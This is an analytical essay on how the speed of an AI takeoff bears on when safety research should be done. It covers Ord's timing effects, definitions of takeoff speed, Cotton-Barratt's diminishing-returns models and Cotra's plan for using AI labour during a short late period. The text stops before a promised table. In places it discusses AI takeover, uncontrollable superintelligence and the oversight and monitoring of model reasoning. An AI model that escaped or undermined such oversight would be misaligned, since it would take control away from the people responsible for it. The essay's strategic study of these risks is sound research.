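# Fast AI takeoff and the case for early safety research

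## What timing models ask, and what a fast takeoff means

AI safety research aims to make advanced AI systems behave as people intend, and to limit the harm when they do not. Much of it looks ahead to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when such AI will arrive or what form it will take, so anyone who funds or does this research must decide when to use their money and researchers. They can use them now, while the problem is hard to understand, or save some of both for the last years before transformative AI, when researchers will understand the systems better and AI may do much of the research itself.

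Timing models quantify this choice. In the simplest case, a funder has a fixed stock of money and researchers and wants to split it between now and later in the way that gives the best chance of a good outcome. Early work is the research people do before AI can do most AI research. Late work is done after that point, in the late period (which some authors call crunch time), which ends when AI is too capable for further safety work to matter. The length of the late period depends on how fast AI improves once it reaches roughly human level, which is why people who argue for starting early so often cite the possibility of a fast takeoff.

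### Ord's five effects

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord in July 2014, describes five effects that make an hour of work worth more at one time than at another. It covers existential risk in general, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, with AI as the main example.

One of the five factors, which Ord calls nearsightedness, favours waiting because people see distant threats poorly. He imagines someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that AI was not the most serious risk, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that mainstream AI researchers would have done her work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. Nobody could blame her for not foreseeing this, but she could have reduced her exposure to bad luck by starting later.

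The other four favour an early start:

- Course setting is work that changes the direction of a larger effort. If a movement is training specialists for one particular risk when it should be training generalists, the sooner someone notices, the less it wastes.
- Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep. A university degree is worth more at the start of a career than near its end, and an organisation that lowers its own risk of collapse gains more by doing so soon.
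- Growth is the use of labour now to get more labour later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought an hour spent on recruiting people to the cause could well produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Serial depth is the need to finish one stage before starting the next, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Deep research may be like this, and extra people at the end cannot then make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this effect. The examples he knew from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

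He then guessed that specific research done early could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that labour that produces growth or a better direction could produce ten times as much value. So he advised spending the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most of the direct research for later. He allowed some early direct research for its indirect benefits, because it shows which risks are credible, earns academic respect and gives a movement something to gather around. When the Global Priorities Project shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that the direct value counts too, since somebody eventually has to do the work, and that trying things teaches researchers what planning would not.

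Ord offered no data for either factor of ten, and both depend on how far away the risk is. He assumed it was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most eminent AI researchers. Forecasts have since moved closer. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. The latest large expert survey they cite still has a median of 2047, while some heads of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years.

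A shorter wait weakens Ord's effects on both sides. A movement that grows by 20 percent a year grows to more than 200 times its original size in thirty years if nothing stops it, but only to two and a half times in five. An investment that returns 3 percent a year more than doubles in thirty years and gains 16 percent in five. Nearsightedness should also weaken, because the systems researchers can study today are more likely to resemble the ones that matter. The "less than a tenth" figure is best read as a guess about research done decades before it is used.

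### Marginal value

To compare an early unit of work with a late one, a model needs the marginal value of each, which is how much one more unit raises the chance of success. If P(W) is the chance of success when the total amount of useful work is W, the marginal value of the next unit is P(W + 1) − P(W). If researchers take the easiest problems first, this difference shrinks as W grows, so one more researcher adds much more to a field of fifty than to a field of five thousand.

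In another exchange under the Global Priorities Project copy of Ord's essay, a commenter suggested that people who join a growing field now will achieve more because they will do a larger share of the total work. The reply was that solving the easy problems early leaves fewer of them for those who come after, so the two effects should cancel. This is right as long as the later researchers would have solved the easy problems anyway. The early researcher then adds one unit of work at the end of the queue, however easy her own problem was. The answer changes if her work draws more people into the field, which is Ord's growth effect again, or if the later researchers never get to do their work.

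If only a share r of a unit of early work bears on the problem people actually face, that unit adds about r times as much to the total as a fully relevant late unit. If savings could always become useful work in time, and if growth and the other effects in Ord's essay were absent, the late unit would be worth more whenever r was below 1. A case for early direct research therefore needs a reason to expect that late work will be scarce or that resources saved for it will go unused. A fast takeoff is the reason people most often have in mind.

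### What authors measure when they measure takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and its speed is measured by how long this takes. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, which summarizes his fourth chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom adds a formula which says that the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Past a point he calls crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself. The formula helps separate the causes of speed, but intelligence has no agreed unit, so it gives no duration until someone supplies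 a scale. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, similarly complains that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord use nearly the same definition as Bostrom, but with different cut-offs. They count a takeoff of months, weeks or days as fast and one of years or decades as slow. They would call a three-month takeoff fast, while Bostrom would call it moderate. Their cut-offs suit the timing question better, since three months and three days would both leave human researchers very little time. From here on, "fast" means months or less. They also allow another end point, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. That could come much later than the point at which AI is able to do that work.

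The other definitions differ in whether they measure the AI's ability or its effect on the world. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) defines takeoff speed as the rate at which the AI's own intelligence changes, regardless of what people notice in the world around them. Paul Christiano, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), uses world output instead. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, so the test is whether the world has a few years of growth far above any in its history before annual growth reaches 100 percent.

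Statisticians already measure output, but the test may never give a result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that takeoff will be fast, replied that he expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. Output would then never double in a single year, so there would be no way to check whether a four-year doubling came first. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a milder problem, which is that steady progress in AI can appear in output figures as a sudden, late acceleration. If AI makes up 1 percent of the economy and doubles in a year, it adds only 1 percent to total output, which would attract little notice. If AI makes up 40 percent of the economy, the same doubling adds 40 percent.

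Ajeya Cotra, in a 2026 post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Her unit is a year of progress at the pace of human scientists over the last two decades. She asks how many such years each calendar year would bring if AI could do all the intellectual work of those scientists in 2028. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will improve its own software for some months while physical technology hardly advances, and will then make centuries of progress at the human pace within months, weeks or days. People who expect a slow takeoff think the feedback also needs robots and factories that build the hardware, so physical progress speeds up earlier and more gradually, though it still makes the world unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics about AI risk expect no takeoff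 at all. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) discusses a similar forecast of hers and calls for thinking harder about what building such technologies would involve.

In a footnote, Cotra writes that on the fast view, a graph of AI capability would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029. A graph of physical technology for the same events would stay nearly flat and then rise sharply. Two people could therefore agree on every event and still disagree about whether the change was sudden. Takeoff measures based only on capability can also differ in where they start. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. This period starts well before human level, so it will generally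 be longer than takeoff as Bostrom defines it.

Capability is the measure to use for timing safety research, because what AI can do determines when the late period begins and ends. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* claims that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. That claim is also about the months in which researchers can work with highly capable systems, regardless of output. Output and physical technology matter because they are what most people outside the AI companies will see.

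### Speed, trend, concentration and warning

People often use "fast takeoff" to mean more than speed. The abstract of Christiano's post equates it with a breakthrough within a small group, as opposed to a continuous acceleration spread across many. This combines claims about speed, a break in the trend, and who holds the technology. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith separately defines a fast takeoff, a concentrated takeoff (one actor ends up with much more powerful AI than anyone else), and an intelligence explosion (AI-driven feedback makes capabilities grow explosively). He notes that a takeoff can be fast without breaking from earlier trends or leaving any group far ahead.

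*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AI Impacts, 2018) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would lead one to expect. Its size is measured in years of progress at the previous rate. In 2007, computer chess made a jump of a little over five years. An abrupt rise in AI capability would also be a discontinuity. AI Impacts concedes that feedback in which AI speeds up AI research would not strictly count, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though people living through it might find it hard to see the difference. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper describe how this feedback might go. A laboratory whose AI can fully replace its staff increases its workforce 100,000-fold, and those AI researchers could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

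An invented example with numbers makes the differences easier to see. Suppose several companies publish a common measure of how much AI research their systems can do, and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The first takes eight months, the second six, the third four and a half, and the fourth a little under three and a half. The systems are now at roughly human level, 22 months after the start. The next ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take nine and a half months altogether. This is a fast takeoff. It is also smooth, because every point lies on the curve that fits the first four doublings, and anyone who trusted that curve could have said beforehand when the takeoff would come and how long it would last. (The curve cannot continue for ever, as it would reach infinity in month 32. The example only needs it to hold for ten more doublings.)

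Whether this counts as a departure from trend depends on what the forecaster expected. Someone who assumed doublings would keep taking about three and a half months would have expected the thousandfold gain to take 34 months, and would record a jump of two years. AI Impacts acknowledges that extrapolating past progress takes judgment, and the result depends heavily on that judgment when the curve is accelerating.

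Concentration depends on the gaps between the companies. A company one month behind the leader when the takeoff begins has systems about four fifths as capable by this measure. If it stays one month behind, the leader is more than eleven times ahead by the end of the ten doublings. In this example, a wide gap opens with no break in the trend. Cotra makes the same point in her Planned Obsolescence post about a six-month lead in AI that turns into a lead of centuries in weapons. AI Impacts, however, suggests that one party could arguably gain a decisive advantage over all others only through a large discontinuity. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could outgrow the rest of the world, but that is a separate dispute.

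The example also made warning easy because everyone could see the right measure from the start. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky holds that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know what to plot, but not at the time. Warning also depends on who has access to the evidence. Sarma and colleagues regard the automation of AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and they think the laboratories are best placed to track it. Outsiders who had to infer it from indirect signals would do far worse. A smooth takeoff could therefore catch most of the world unprepared, and an abrupt one could come after the public had expected something like it for years.

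The speed of takeoff therefore matters to a timing model in two ways. A fast takeoff shortens the late period, which leaves less time for late work and can raise the marginal value of earlier work. This is why Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise aiming present safety research at fast takeoffs. A fast takeoff can also arrive without a "fire alarm", the term in spending models for a signal that funders should start spending what they have saved.

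## How a shorter late period raises the value of early work

The argument for aiming present research at fast takeoffs starts from how much safety work each kind of takeoff allows. In *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) describe a slow takeoff as giving researchers years in which they can see what kind of AI they must make safe. They thought this could make the research several times more valuable than research done in advance. The total amount of safety work might also grow to perhaps hundreds of times what people had done before, because support for it might match or exceed support for work on climate change once the danger looked imminent to the public.

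In a fast takeoff, most of this extra work never happens. Earlier work then makes up a large share of all the safety work there will ever be, and one more unit of it should make a larger difference. So Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised technical researchers to concentrate on fast takeoffs as a hedge, even though they thought a slow takeoff would be much better. They limited the advice to technical research because strategic decisions can change how likely a fast takeoff is.

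Ord's point about serial depth was that a large late workforce may not make up for a late start if research has to proceed in stages. In the joint post, he and Cotton-Barratt expected the quantity of late work to outweigh this concern, and they added that a slower takeoff also leaves more time for sequential work.

The post contains no formula, and its figure of "perhaps hundreds of times" is a guess. How much that figure matters depends on how quickly the value of extra work falls as the total amount of work grows.

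### Why marginal value falls as one over the total

Cotton-Barratt dealt with that question in a series of essays on problems whose difficulty nobody knows. He assumes that people solve a problem as soon as they have put in D units of work, but that they don't know D even to within a factor of ten. He proposes that people this unsure treat every doubling of difficulty between x (easiest) and y (hardest) as equally likely. A difficulty of 100 to 200 researcher-years is then as likely as one of 10,000 to 20,000.

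The chance that a total of W units is enough equals the share of the range that lies below W, measured on a logarithmic scale:

P(W) = ln(W/x) / ln(y/x)

The marginal value is the slope of this curve:

dP/dW = 1 / (W × ln(y/x))

The term ln(y/x) measures how wide the uncertainty is and stays the same as work accumulates, so marginal value is proportional to 1/W. Suppose the difficulty could lie anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. Each doubling of the total work then adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Doubling from 100 takes 100 researcher-years and doubling from 10,000 takes 10,000, so each year of work in the larger field adds one-hundredth as much to the chance of success.

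For the timing question, W is the total when people need the solution. This is because an early researcher's work adds to that final total, however small the field was when she joined.

The same curve can describe a whole field. Cotton-Barratt supposes that a field has about the same number of problems in each tenfold range of difficulty, and that hard problems are on average no more useful than easy ones. Every doubling of effort then yields about the same benefit. He also tried a case in which researchers cannot tell which problems are easy and spread their effort evenly over 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. Between 200 and 1,000 units of work, the marginal return fell by a factor of about 4, where the 1/W rule predicts 5. Between 1,000 and 2,000, it fell by a factor of 1.4, where the rule predicts 2. Returns diminished somewhat more slowly than the rule predicts, and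 the error was larger as the field neared completion.

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes a shorter argument for logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt gave in a talk. The post defines marginal impact as importance times tractability times neglectedness. If importance and tractability stay constant and neglectedness is one over the resources spent, returns are logarithmic. But this more or less assumes the conclusion, and the argument from ignorance about difficulty supports it better.

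The argument is weaker when people know something about the difficulty. If a project includes a routine part that takes 1,000 units, no total below that can succeed. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000 units, a lot of the probability belongs near that figure. The rule also cannot hold over every scale, because the probabilities would not add up to one. Cotton-Barratt thought it could still be accurate to within a factor of about two over the central range. An S-shaped success curve, where the first units of work help very little, would depart from the rule more seriously.

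### AI soon and AI later

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used the 1/W rule to compare safety research aimed at two possible arrival dates for roughly human-level AI. "Soon" meant within 20 years (by about 2035), and "later" meant 20 to 70 years away. Almost everyone thought "later" much more likely. But only the people working at the time could prepare for AI that came soon, while decades of further researchers could prepare for AI that came later, probably in a richer world that paid the problem more attention.

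In his model, the value of an extra unit of work aimed at a scenario is the probability p of the scenario, times the relevance r of work done now, divided by the total relevance-weighted work W that the problem will have received when AI arrives. Comparing the two scenarios gives

value(soon) / value(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × r(soon)/r(later) × W(later)/W(soon)

(Cotton-Barratt writes relevance as n and total resources as r.) The formula assumes that an extra unit now doesn't change how much work other people do. His appendix adds a ratio comparing how wide the uncertainty about difficulty is for the two problems. He left it out of the simple version because it is seldom large. If one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, the ratio would be 2. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* also uses logarithmic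 returns to argue that tractability differs less between problems than people often suppose.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, for the other ratios. He also asked how much work people had already done on each problem, which he needed for a second model.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | Eight estimates, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
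| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the time AI arrives, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The product of the first three medians is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An extra unit of work aimed at AI soon was therefore worth about three times as much as one aimed at AI later, even though AI later was four and a half times as likely.

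The lowest estimates in those three rows give an answer of 0.12, and the highest give 153. No single respondent necessarily gave all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's might turn a definite preference for one aim into a definite preference for the other. The respondents discussed only the probabilities before answering. Cotton-Barratt thought better estimates might be easy to get, and the Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* lists a recommended grant of $119,670 for him to study the question. According to the Institute's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, he planned to combine existing forecasts of AI timelines with expert judgement, and to estimate nearsightedness from historical predictions about how people would deal with coming challenges.

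The probability ratio is the most obviously outdated number. A ratio of 0.22 means an 18 percent chance of "soon" if AI comes within 70 years. Many forecasts now centre on the 2030s. With even odds and the other inputs unchanged, the formula would give 15.

The safety field has also grown, though. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time technical safety staff and estimates growth of 21 percent a year since 2010. One commenter who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this research then, which would imply growth of about 35 percent a year, and the post's author agreed that the 2015 figure was too high. Two of the three largest categories are interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) and the safety of large language models. Both are probably more useful if AI comes soon, so the total work on that scenario has risen along with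 its probability. The table's median of 10 may still be reasonable, since a field that grows by 21 percent a year takes twelve years to increase its total work tenfold.

Cotton-Barratt's ratio also assumes that averting a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever it would have happened. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* drops this assumption. Its two authors separately estimate how good the future would be if humanity avoids an AI takeover and AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Their absolute figures differ by a factor of three to five, but both rate the 2035 case above the 2027 case, by 29 and 54 percent, mainly because they think extreme concentration of power is more likely on the shortest timeline. A correction of that size would lower Cotton-Barratt's 3.3 to between 2.1 and 2.6. This suggests that the omission does not overturn his result, but the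 evidence is weak, since one of the authors calls several of the inputs "illegible guesses".

### From arrival dates to takeoff speeds

Cotton-Barratt compared arrival dates, and he did not apply the formula to takeoff speeds. The extension below is not in his paper. It seems a natural one, because the 1/W rule doesn't depend on why one scenario receives less work than another. With a fast takeoff in place of AI soon and a slow takeoff in place of AI later, the formula becomes

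value(fast) / value(slow) = p(fast)/p(slow) × r(fast)/r(slow) × W(slow)/W(fast)

Early and late work on AI accumulate over different numbers of years, and the same early work can precede a fast or a slow takeoff. Let E be the total early work and L the total late work, both weighted by relevance, so that W = E + L. Only L depends on the speed of takeoff.

Let all the early work equal one unit (E = 1). Suppose a fast takeoff leaves time for an equal amount of late work (L = 1) and a slow one leaves time for a hundred times as much (L = 100), which is somewhat below Cotton-Barratt and Ord's "hundreds". The total is 2 in the fast takeoff and 101 in the slow one, so the marginal value of early work is proportional to 1/2 and 1/101 respectively, a ratio of about 50 to 1.

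To turn these into probabilities, suppose the difficulty could lie anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000 on the same scale. The chance of success is then 33 percent in the fast takeoff and 75 percent in the slow one. One percent more early work raises that chance by 0.054 percentage points in the fast takeoff and 0.0011 in the slow one. This is why Cotton-Barratt and Ord could prefer slow takeoffs and still tell researchers to prepare for fast ones.

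The 50 to 1 ratio does not include how likely each takeoff is. If a fast takeoff has a 10 percent chance, its odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying by those odds lowers the ratio to about 5.6 to 1.

The ratio also depends heavily on how much late work fits into a fast takeoff. If L were 10 in that case instead of 1, perhaps because AI did much of the research, the total would be 11 and the ratio only about 9 to 1. The rate of diminishing returns matters even more. Cotton-Barratt warned that the logarithmic assumption was "doing quite a bit of work" in his models. If marginal value were inversely proportional to the square root of total work, the 50 to 1 ratio would become 7 to 1, and if it were inversely proportional to the square, about 2,550 to 1.

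Uncertainty about the amount of late work, W, also lowers the ratio. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the calculation should use the average of 1/W, not one over the average of W. Suppose a slow takeoff is equally likely to bring 10 or 190 units of late work. The average of W is still 100, but the average of 1/W is now about 1/20, so the ratio drops from 50 to about 10. Most of the value of early work in slow takeoffs comes from cases where much less late work gets done than expected.

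The same issue is central to an exchange in the comments on *Which questions can't we punt*. The post argues that AI strategy researchers should mostly leave alone any question that can wait until the capacity for such research is a hundred times what it is today. A commenter replied that nobody can be sure the extra capacity will reach a given question in time. The AI company where the takeoff happens may not do the work, AI may be slow to become good at that kind of thinking, or people may need the answer sooner than they expected. With a 50 percent chance of a hundredfold increase and a 50 percent chance of no appreciable increase, present work on the question loses about half its value, and with a 90 percent chance of the increase it loses about nine tenths. The reply accepted this arithmetic but argued that 90 percent was often too low. It suggested that someone living before the industrial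 revolution could have predicted that there would be far more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the moon. The commenter still found it hard to get above 90 percent for more than a few topics. If nobody works on a particular problem during a slow takeoff, the slow takeoff is as bad for that problem as a fast one.

The relevance ratio probably differs between kinds of work. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that a slow takeoff would bring such large economic and technological changes that earlier work on institutions or public policy might be irrelevant by the time it mattered. This would put the ratio for policy research above 1 and strengthen the case for aiming such research at fast-takeoff scenarios. The ratio could fall below 1 for technical research on present systems if a fast takeoff came from a new method that those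 systems do not use.

The 50 to 1 ratio compares the value of early work in the two kinds of takeoff, so even if it were reliable, it would not settle whether to spend now or save. In the example's fast takeoff, an extra unit of late work is also worth 1/2, and a unit saved until then would probably be better aimed. A shorter late period therefore raises the value of all work done in time. It favours early work over saving only to the extent that people cannot turn savings into useful research within those few months.

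A shorter late period affects funders differently from researchers. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* makes a similar distinction when comparing AI arrival dates, and says takeoff is likely to be slower if AI arrives later. On short timelines, it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars on new projects, because there is little time to start them or train researchers. A slow takeoff might give funders a long period in which to pay for AI systems that can do research at a human level and don't need to be recruited. The post therefore suggests that experienced researchers who can start immediately should focus on short timelines, and that funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035.

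### When early work multiplies late work

The calculation so far assumes that extra early work leaves the amount of late work unchanged. Cotton-Barratt called this assumption "particularly questionable" and built a second model on the opposite extreme assumption. In this model, the attention and work that a problem has already received lead to more work, so the total grows exponentially until people need a solution. If someone raises the total so far by 1 percent, it stays 1 percent higher at every later date.

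Under logarithmic returns, a 1 percent increase adds the same chance of success whether the total is ten researcher-years or ten million. The arrival date therefore drops out. One unit of work is a larger percentage of a smaller total, so what matters is H, the work people have done on each problem up to now:

value(soon) / value(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × H(later)/H(soon)

The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work aimed at AI later about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at AI soon. Cotton-Barratt thought the assumption of unending growth was unrealistic and biased towards AI later. He had chosen the two models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that the two aims were of similar value, to within a few orders of magnitude, and that the models weakly supported more work aimed at AI soon. The models also suggested that work aimed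 at AI later is useful mainly for the further work it attracts.

The same idea applies to takeoff speeds. Suppose late work is proportional to early work, L = kE, with k = 1 in a fast takeoff and k = 100 in a slow one. Total work is (1 + k)E, and its logarithm is ln(1 + k) + ln E. A larger k raises the chance of success, but the slope with respect to E is 1/E for any k. With E = 1, the marginal value of early work is 1 in both takeoffs, so the ratio between the fast and slow cases is 1 to 1 instead of 50 to 1.

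When early work multiplies late work in this way, the marginal value of early work doubles in the fast takeoff, from 1/2 to 1, and rises about a hundredfold in the slow one, from 1/101 to 1. If this assumption is right, the case for early work is strong at any takeoff speed.

In real cases, late work presumably rises with early work, but less than proportionally. One way to model this is L = kEᵃ, where L is late work, E is early work, and a is the percentage by which late work rises when early work rises by 1 percent. At E = 1, the marginal value of early work is (1 + ak)/(1 + k).

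| a | Fast takeoff (k = 1) | Slow takeoff (k = 100) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.020 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a very weak effect of early work on late work changes the answer. At a = 0.1, ten percent more early work produces only about one percent more late work, but the ratio falls from 50 to 5. A slow takeoff has so much late work that a small percentage of it outweighs the early work itself. The 50 to 1 ratio is reliable only for early work that has almost no influence on what later researchers do.

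### Which work adds and which multiplies

The LessWrong post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* draws the same distinction for research done with AI's help. In the additive model, humans do some of the research needed to make AI safe, AI does more, and only the total matters. In the multiplicative model, human experts direct and judge the work of AI researchers, and progress is limited by how well they can do this. The post suggests that under the multiplicative model, each unit of understanding people gain today might be worth ten times as much in the late period, though the figure is only illustrative.

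Solutions to well-defined technical problems seem closest to the additive case. If AI could find the same solution within the late period, finding it now adds little beyond its own share of the total. In the formula, a fast takeoff raises the value of such work the most, provided the work remains relevant.

Methods for supervising AI are closer to the multiplicative case. One reply to the post compares two ways a person could prepare before crunch time to make progress on a favourite problem. They could study the problem itself, so that they can supervise AIs working on it as an academic supervises graduate students. Or they could work on oversight, which includes monitoring a model's reasoning and formally verifying its output, so that people can use more capable AI without raising the risk of catastrophe. According to the reply, oversight will probably help more, because fear of using the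 strongest AI will hold research back for longer than a shortage of expert supervisors. Better oversight would also help with everyone's problem at once.

The post's author objected that nobody can measure "the same risk" scientifically without the basic research that oversight work would displace. The other side suggested treating two plans for using the AI as equally risky if a safety team is equally worried by both. This makes the comparison workable in practice, but the size of the multiplier then depends on the team's judgement. If the team is wrong about which AI it can trust, better oversight tools may increase the amount of late work without producing more useful work.

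Expertise may also make late work more productive. Another participant reported getting value from language models only on subjects he almost knew already, where he could quickly recognise a wrong answer. He thought such models multiply a user's competence, which for some users might be negative. *Which questions can't we punt* argues similarly for work on basic concepts, because AI may learn to do strategic research within an existing framework before it can devise a better one. Good concepts would then make a large amount of AI research more useful.

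The value of early recruitment is harder to determine because it depends on why the safety field grows. The field appears to have grown roughly exponentially, as the growth model requires, but we can't tell from staff counts whether earlier researchers attracted the later ones or progress in AI attracted both. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's slow takeoff scenario relies mostly on the second explanation, since the extra hundredfold increase comes from public alarm at an approaching danger. If that alarm would attract the same number of people regardless of the field's size, a recruit today adds one person's work and the 50 to 1 ratio applies. If the newcomers need experienced researchers to train and direct them, the size of the early field limits how much they can achieve.

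Some preparation has a fixed lead time, so it cannot be left to late work. A comment on *Which questions can't we punt* gives monitoring biological threats and defending against them as an example, and mentions building political coalitions as another possibility. More thinking by AI would not remove all the delays. For such a task, a takeoff of months may leave no time for useful late work, in which case L = 0 and the total is E. If a slow takeoff allows a hundred units of late work, early work on the task is worth 101 times as much in the fast takeoff as in the slow one.

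## How much safety research fits into the late period

The 50 to 1 ratio would fall to about 9 to 1 if a fast takeoff left time for ten times as much late work as the example assumed. A late period of a few months could include that much work or more, because AI might expand the workforce from hundreds of people to the equivalent of many thousands. Whether this makes up for the missing time depends on how well the research divides among many workers, and on whether anyone puts the AI to work on safety.

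### Cotra's plan for the last year

In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety in 2024, said that once AI has automated AI research at a leading company, ten to thirty years of progress at the earlier pace might take a year or two, or even six months. Her interviewer, Wiblin, summarises her view of the time left before uncontrollable superintelligence as "perhaps a year or less", which is around the upper limit of a fast takeoff.

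Cotra's plan is to use this time to move as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protecting people from it. That labour would go into alignment (getting AI to want what its developers intend), defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and tools that help people negotiate and make decisions. Each generation of AI would help people control the next. She says the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this.

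She expects AI to be most useful to safety research in the late period, because AI that is good at AI research can also be used to fill gaps in AI's own skills. If the systems are poor at biodefence or moral philosophy, for example, people could have them train versions that are better at it. But she doesn't think anyone should wait until then to use AI in safety research.

The plan needs a period in which AI is very useful for safety research but not yet uncontrollable. Cotra thinks that this period must last at least six months or a year without any special effort to slow down, and that people must be able to see it coming. If AI goes from a threshold of general ability to superintelligence within days or weeks, the plan fails. It could also fail in a longer takeoff if AI becomes extremely good at AI research before it is good at anything else. People would then know they had six months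 left but have no AI that could help them.

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith calls the useful period a "sweet spot". Its length depends partly on how well people's precautions prevent AI from taking over, so early work on oversight can make the late period longer as well as more productive.

Funders would have to change what they pay for. At the time of the interview, more than 80 percent of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries. Cotra thought AI might outperform most of the grantees in a few years, and that the money should then go mostly to computing. She and Wiblin discussed keeping billions of dollars ready for this.

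Money alone may not be enough. A company far ahead of its competitors might keep its best systems to itself, or charge more than a foundation can afford because it could use the same processors to train its next model. Cotra suggests hedging against high prices by owning processors, or shares in companies such as Nvidia that profit when computing is scarce. She expects AI labour to be on sale at the start of the late period but is much less sure about what happens after that. A foundation would also have to decide quickly. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee usually proposed a grant and two to four layers of staff then considered it, a process poorly suited to spending a billion dollars in a few weeks.

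### Trading labour for time

A simple formula shows how far extra labour can replace lost time:

R = T × Nᵏ

R is the amount of research, T is the length of the late period in months, and N is the number of researchers, human or AI, who work in parallel. The exponent k, which is unrelated to the k in L = kE, measures how well the work divides among them. If k is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the amount of research. If k is less than 1, doubling the number adds less, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The increase is 41 percent if k is 0.5 and 23 percent if k is 0.3.

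Cutting the late period from 12 months to 3 divides R by four. To make up for this, Nᵏ has to rise fourfold, which means multiplying N by 4^(1/k). That factor is 16 if k is 0.5 and about 100 if k is 0.3.

| Late period cut from 12 months to | Labour needed, k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 16 times | 102 times |
| 1 month | 12 times | 144 times | about 4,000 times |

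Doing the research in three months also increases the total labour needed. Sixteen times as many researchers working for a quarter of the time is four times as many researcher-months, and 102 times as many researchers is about 25 times as many. If the price of labour stayed the same, a funder would have to save four or about 25 times as much money to get the same research done.

AI may also think faster than people, which is different from having more AI. A team that thinks ten times as fast does ten months of thinking in each month. For thinking, though not for other work, greater speed therefore has the same effect as a longer T, and k doesn't reduce it.

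Whether N can rise a hundredfold depends on how companies use their AI. Cotra imagines a company that has AI labour equal to 100,000 very able people but assigns the equivalent of only about 100 to safety. She thinks the plan is most likely to fail this way, because the company will be under great pressure from its competitors. Wiblin notes that no company has committed to redirecting a specific share of its AI labour.

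The next table applies the formula to her example. It assumes a late period of three months and adds the AI labour to that of the roughly 600 people who did technical safety research full time in 2025. It also assumes that each AI researcher is as good as one of those people. The last two columns show how many months the 600 people would need to do the same research on their own.

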